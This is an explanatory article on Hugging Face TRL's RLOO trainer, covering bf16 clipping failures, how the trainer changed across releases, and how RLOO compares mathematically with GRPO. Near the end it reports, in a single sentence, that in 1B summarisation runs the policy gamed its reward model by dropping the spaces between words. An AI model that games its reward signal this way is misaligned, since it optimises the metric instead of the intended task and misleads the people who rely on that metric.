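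The team traced the failure in the second row to what it calls phantom clipping. Rounding pushes a token's ratio past the limit, so the loss treats the token as if the policy had already changed its probability enough. By the third step the policy had barely changed, yet clipping affected 13.5% of tokens, compared with 1.0% when both sides computed in bf16. The team then left the rounding errors in place but raised the clipping limit so far that almost no token could reach it. The model learned the task about as well as with matched precision. This direct test, which the 2024 post lacks, shows that clipping, rather than the errors themselves, prevented learning on this task.

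The report also helps explain why a normal distribution underestimates clipping. Tokens to which the model gave very low probabilities had errors about 50 times larger than those of common tokens. One such token can push a whole completion past the limit.

The failing run in the 2026 case computed training in fp32 and generation in bf16, whereas the 2024 RLOO trainer used bf16 for both. Hugging Face's default recommendation in 2026 is to keep the weights in fp32 and compute both training and generation in bf16. That works for GRPO, which clips individual tokens, but matching formats did not prevent the problem in RLOO. Small differences remained between the two calculations, and the ratio over the whole completion accumulated them. The report's preferred option, fp16 for training and generation, would have helped in both cases.

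The 2026 report does not cite the 2024 post either. This is surprising because Lewis Tunstall co-wrote the report and gave feedback on the post.

### Mismatches that clipping cannot detect

Two papers from October 2026 show that fixing the clipping ratio does not remove every harmful effect of bf16. Neither cites the 2024 post.

Ke, Cai and Wang (2026), in *Where Rounding Happens Matters*, studied training with bf16 used for both generation and training. Software can merge several operations and round only the final result, or run them separately and round after each. When generation and training did this differently, performance first improved and then collapsed. Ke and colleagues made the training software round in the same places as the generation software in the step that encodes token positions. That change alone prevented collapse in all four models tested and made the training computation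 take about 1 to 2% longer. It reduced the average mismatch by only 3 to 22% in the three models measured, so the location of an error may matter more than its size.

Ke and colleagues also compute both the numerator and denominator of the clipping ratio with the training software. Doing the same in the RLOO trainer would have removed the false clipping at the first step, but required an extra pass. Without the rounding fix, their runs still collapsed because the completions came from a slightly different policy. The resulting bias was probably less serious in the 2024 benchmark, where the completions were short summaries, than in their runs, which allowed completions of up to 10,240 tokens.

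*bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates* (Gao and Gao, 2026) examines a different loss of information. Many systems update weights in fp32 and then round them to bf16 for the software that generates completions. Most updates are too small to change the rounded weights. In a 1.7B model, only 0.4 to 0.5% of the rounded weights changed at each step, and the policy generating the completions lagged 50 to 150 steps behind the fp32 weights. The clipping ratio stays near 1 because its numerator and denominator are both computed from the rounded weights.

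Gao and Gao propose rounding each weight up or down at random, so that the rounded value is correct on average, and computing the training loss on the same rounded copy that generates the completions. Across 25 matched pairs of runs, their method scored more than one point higher in 18, about the same in 6 and lower in 1, with an average gain of 6.1 points. The gains were largest on logic puzzles with long answers. In the one pair where the method did worse, the lag had been useful, because without it the model quickly stopped writing out its reasoning and gave only answers. The models had at most 4 billion parameters, and several comparisons used only one run per method.

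## What became of the trainer and the method?

As of late 2026, RLOO is still one of TRL's stable trainers, while Hugging Face now classes PPO and several other methods as experimental. GRPO, a close relative of RLOO, has become far better known. Since 2025, Hugging Face has kept the two trainers as similar as it can.

### From version 0.9.3 to version 1

Hugging Face released the RLOO trainer in June 2024 with TRL 0.9.3. The release notes, reproduced in NewReleases' *v0.9.3 RLOO / PPOv2 Trainer, RM Visualization*, also announce PPOv2, an experimental trainer that followed OpenAI's PPO code more closely than TRL's existing PPO trainer. In version 0.12, later that year, Hugging Face deleted the old PPO trainer and gave PPOv2 its name, according to NewReleases.

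The RLOO trainer kept its original design until Shirin Yamani rewrote Huang's code for version 0.22, in late summer 2025. Hugging Face announced in its *Releases*, "You can now use this trainer exactly like GRPO."

The rewrite changed what a user has to supply. In the example in Hugging Face's 2024 post, the user loads three models (the policy, the reference model and the reward model) and passes them all to the trainer. In the example in the 2026 documentation, the user passes only a model name, a dataset and a reward function. The reward function can be any Python function that takes a list of completions and returns one number for each. It might count tokens, check that an answer follows a required format, or compare the answer with a known solution. A user can combine several reward functions, and can still use a reward model.

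The example task has changed as well. Right after the rewrite, Hugging Face's documentation used a toy reward, the number of different letters in the completion. The current example trains a model with half a billion parameters on mathematics problems and rewards correct answers. A second example listed in the *TRL documentation* also uses mathematics. Neither mathematics example involves human preferences, so the documentation now introduces the trainer, which was originally meant for RLHF, with a task that is not RLHF.

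Using a reward function instead of a reward model also removes the reward model from memory, but this barely changes the comparison with PPO. RLOO would then need 18 bytes per parameter and PPO 34, so RLOO would save 47% instead of 44%.

A more important change for the algorithm is that the trainer now takes one gradient step per batch by default, instead of the four used in the 2024 benchmark. Hugging Face notes that this makes the update plain REINFORCE. If users choose several steps, the trainer still clips the probability ratio of the whole completion, and it now logs how often this happens.

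### Why RLOO is stable and PPO is not

Hugging Face promises not to change the interface of TRL's stable trainers without warning, but it can alter or remove experimental trainers in any release. In version 0.26, it moved PPO, online DPO and several other methods to the experimental part of the library and left RLOO in place. Hugging Face's post *TRL v1.0* (2026), which announced that version on 31 March, lists RLOO among the stable trainers, along with GRPO, DPO, supervised fine-tuning and reward modelling.

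The front page of the documentation for version 1 of Hugging Face's *TRL* lists six online methods. It marks four of them as experimental, including PPO, but not GRPO or RLOO. A later edition of the page has the same markings.

This is a striking reversal for PPO, but it is weak evidence that RLOO is popular. Hugging Face decides which methods to support by weighing how much people use them against how much work they take to maintain, and it adds that some qualify because the team can make them easy to maintain. RLOO takes very little work. The same post gives it as the main example of deliberate copying, with large parts of the RLOO and GRPO trainers duplicated "almost line for line" so that whoever fixes one can easily fix the other. PPO needs a value model, and so a good deal of code that no other trainer shares. The list is not a ranking by quality either, since online DPO is experimental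 even though it did slightly better than RLOO in the mathematics comparison by Noukhovitch and colleagues.

GRPO gets most of the attention in *TRL*, Hugging Face's library. The package page for version 1.11 has short introductory examples for five trainers, but none for RLOO. It recommends GRPO as more memory-efficient than PPO, which was the main argument for RLOO in 2024. New features also tend to reach GRPO first. Version 0.23 gave it a correction for the mismatch between generation and training software, and version 0.26 let it train models that call external tools. Plans for the library after 1.0 included an asynchronous version of GRPO.

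One of those plans, to have TRL print advice during training, is relevant to the rounding problem. Hugging Face gives a sample message in which the clipping ratio was out of bounds for 43% of updates and the advice is to lower the learning rate. Lowering it makes sense if the policy is changing too fast, but could make matters worse if rounding errors cause the clipping. In the company's own test of phantom clipping, the run that failed at a low learning rate succeeded at one ten times higher.

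### One division apart

DeepSeek introduced GRPO in its DeepSeekMath paper in 2024, the same year as the Cohere paper, and later used it to train the reasoning model R1. Like RLOO, GRPO has no value model and compares completions of the same prompt.

The advantages are almost the same. For a completion with reward r, in a group of k with mean reward m, RLOO's advantage is

k/(k − 1) × (r − m).

GRPO computes each completion's advantage as (r − m) / s, where r is the completion's reward, and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the k rewards. In the post's example, m is 4 and s is 3.16 (dividing the sum of squared deviations by k − 1).

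| Reward | Reward minus mean | RLOO advantage | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3 | −4 | −0.95 |
| 2 | −2 | −2.67 | −0.63 |
| 5 | 1 | 1.33 | 0.32 |
| 8 | 4 | 5.33 | 1.26 |

RLOO's values are all 4.2 times GRPO's. If every prompt had the same spread of rewards, this difference would amount to a change in the learning rate. Adam, which scales its steps by the recent size of the gradients, would cancel most of that change.

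But the spread of rewards varies between prompts. Suppose another prompt gets rewards of 3.97, 3.98, 4.01 and 4.04. The deviations from the mean are a hundredth of those in the table, and so are RLOO's advantages. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which is also a hundred times smaller, so its advantages are the same as before. If the rewards come from a reward model, differences of a few hundredths may well be noise, but GRPO would give them as much weight as the difference between rewards of 1 and 8.

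### Does the division bias learning?

The best-known objection comes from *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, a 2025 paper that proposed a modified method called Dr. GRPO. Hugging Face summarises the objection as a "question-level difficulty bias" in its *GRPO Trainer* documentation and lets users switch the division off.

The bias is easiest to see when the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The next table gives the advantages for a group of eight answers.

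| Correct answers out of 8 | RLOO, correct | RLOO, wrong | GRPO, correct | GRPO, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | −0.14 | 2.47 | −0.35 |
| 4 | 0.57 | −0.57 | 0.94 | −0.94 |
| 7 | 0.14 | −1.00 | 0.35 | −2.47 |

With eight answers per question, GRPO's advantages are 1.6 times RLOO's when half the answers are correct, and 2.5 times when only one is correct or only one is wrong. GRPO therefore gives very hard and very easy questions about 50% more weight than RLOO does, relative to questions with half the answers correct. The effect is stronger in larger groups, which can contain rarer successes. With one correct answer out of 64, the relative weight is four times RLOO's.

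It is possible to say exactly what GRPO maximises instead. Let p be the probability that the policy answers a question correctly. RLOO's average update for that question is ∇p, the direction that raises p fastest. In a large group the standard deviation is close to √(p(1 − p)), so GRPO's average update is approximately

∇p / √(p(1 − p)) = ∇(2 arcsin √p).

RLOO raises the average success rate, while GRPO raises the average of 2 arcsin √p, where p is the success rate on a question. This curve is steepest near 0 and 1, so improving from 1% to 11% on a question, or from 89% to 99%, counts about 2.4 times as much as improving from 45% to 55%.

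Whether this is a fault depends on what the developer wants. Extra weight on hard questions is easy to defend, since a rare correct answer may carry more information than another success on a question the model often solves. Extra weight on nearly solved questions is harder to justify, but the division always adds both. A developer who wants to favour hard questions could keep RLOO's advantage estimate and weight those questions more heavily.

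The division does have a practical use, though. Hugging Face warns that without it, the size of each update depends on the scale of the rewards and on which prompts are in the batch. If rewards ranged from 0 to 100 on one task and from 0 to 1 on another, the first task would dominate. Adam does not fix this, because it adjusts the size of the whole update and not the balance between prompts. The problem mostly disappears when every reward is 0 or 1, as in the mathematics example, so there is least reason to divide on the kind of task that made GRPO famous.

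The 2025 paper *Tricks or Traps?* proposes a compromise that subtracts the mean reward of each prompt's group but divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch. Because all prompts share one divisor, their relative weights stay the same as in RLOO, but the overall scale of the rewards no longer matters. According to Hugging Face's summary, this consistently beat GRPO when combined with a different way of averaging the loss over tokens. The result is encouraging for RLOO's weighting, but because the two changes were made together, it does not show how much the divisor contributed.

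### Length and the KL penalty

GRPO originally also divided each completion's loss by its length. Each token in a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens was then pushed down a tenth as hard as each token in a wrong answer of 100 tokens, so the policy could reduce the penalty per token by writing more. Dr. GRPO divides by a fixed number instead, such as the maximum length. TRL divides by the total number of tokens by default, which Hugging Face acknowledges reduces this length bias but doesn't remove it.

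RLOO never had this problem, because it sums the log-probabilities of a completion's tokens without dividing by their number. Dr. GRPO removes both divisions, so its gradient is the same as RLOO's up to a constant factor, provided there is no KL penalty and the policy takes one step per batch. With several steps per batch the two differ, because GRPO clips each token's ratio separately while RLOO clips the ratio of the whole completion.

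The KL penalty is the other remaining difference. RLOO subtracts it from the reward before computing the advantage, and the trainer treats the result as a fixed number. GRPO leaves the reward alone and adds the penalty to the loss, token by token. If the policy gives a token probability p and the reference model gives it q, the penalty in Hugging Face's documentation is

q/p − log(q/p) − 1.

This estimate is never negative, unlike RLOO's simple difference of log-probabilities, and its average over the policy's tokens is the same KL divergence. Differentiating it gives (1 − q/p) × ∇ log p. When the tokens come from the current policy, the ∇ log p term averages to zero, for the same reason that RLOO's baseline adds no bias. The other term averages to −Σ q × ∇ log p, which is the gradient of the KL divergence in the opposite direction, from the reference model to the policy.

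The two directions nearly agree while the policy stays close to the reference model. When they differ, RLOO's penalty falls mainly on text that the reference model is very unlikely to produce, while GRPO's gradient mainly keeps the policy from assigning too little probability to text that the reference model is likely to produce. TRL 0.26 added an alternative estimator from DeepSeek, which Hugging Face lists as unbiased.

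This difference doesn't affect many GRPO users, because TRL now sets β to 0 for GRPO by default, which turns off the KL penalty. Hugging Face cites several studies of reasoning models that found the penalty unnecessary. That finding may not apply to training on human preferences, because a reward model is easier to exploit than a program that checks the final answer to a mathematics problem. The policy exploited the reward model in the 1B summarisation runs where it learned to leave out the spaces between words.

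### Adoption outside TRL

RLOO has spread as an algorithm, but this does not mean that people use Hugging Face's trainer. Hugging Face's announcement of TRL 1.0 compared it with eight other training libraries. Two, OpenRLHF and veRL, offer RLOO. Five offer GRPO or something close to it, and a sixth was working on it. veRL is built for very large models and has been tested at 671 billion parameters, so developers can use RLOO on models much larger than those in the 2024 benchmark.

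The ms-swift library treats RLOO as a variant of GRPO. Swift's *REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO)* describes two settings that turn GRPO into RLOO. The first replaces GRPO's advantage with the leave-one-out version, and the second moves the KL penalty from the loss into the reward. Calling RLOO a variant of GRPO is probably the most accurate way to present the relationship. It also explains why RLOO has so little visibility, since a developer who switches off GRPO's divisions is using nearly the same method without calling it RLOO.

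Use of TRL's RLOO trainer is hard to estimate. TRL gets about 3 million downloads a month, compared with roughly 100,000 for veRL and 3,600 for OpenRLHF. But that total covers every trainer in the library and includes downloads by users of other tools built on TRL, such as Unsloth and Axolotl.

Cohere gets most of the credit for the method. The notes for version 0.9.3 call RLOO a new algorithm "proposed by Ahmadian et al from Cohere", which overstates its novelty, since the baseline was at least five years old. Ahmadian and colleagues do deserve credit for arguing that it suits language models and for the experiments behind that argument. The current documentation cites their paper as the source of the method and credits Huang with contributing the trainer and Yamani with later reworking it.

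The post has had more influence as teaching material. Lambert's textbook cites it and prints a corrected version of its loss code. Hugging Face also published a Chinese translation, *将强化学习重新引入 RLHF*, which, like the original, thanks Ahmadian for a compact way of computing the advantages. The explanation has probably lasted better than the software, since the RLOO trainer now matches the GRPO trainer almost line for line and can't contain much of what Huang wrote in 2024.
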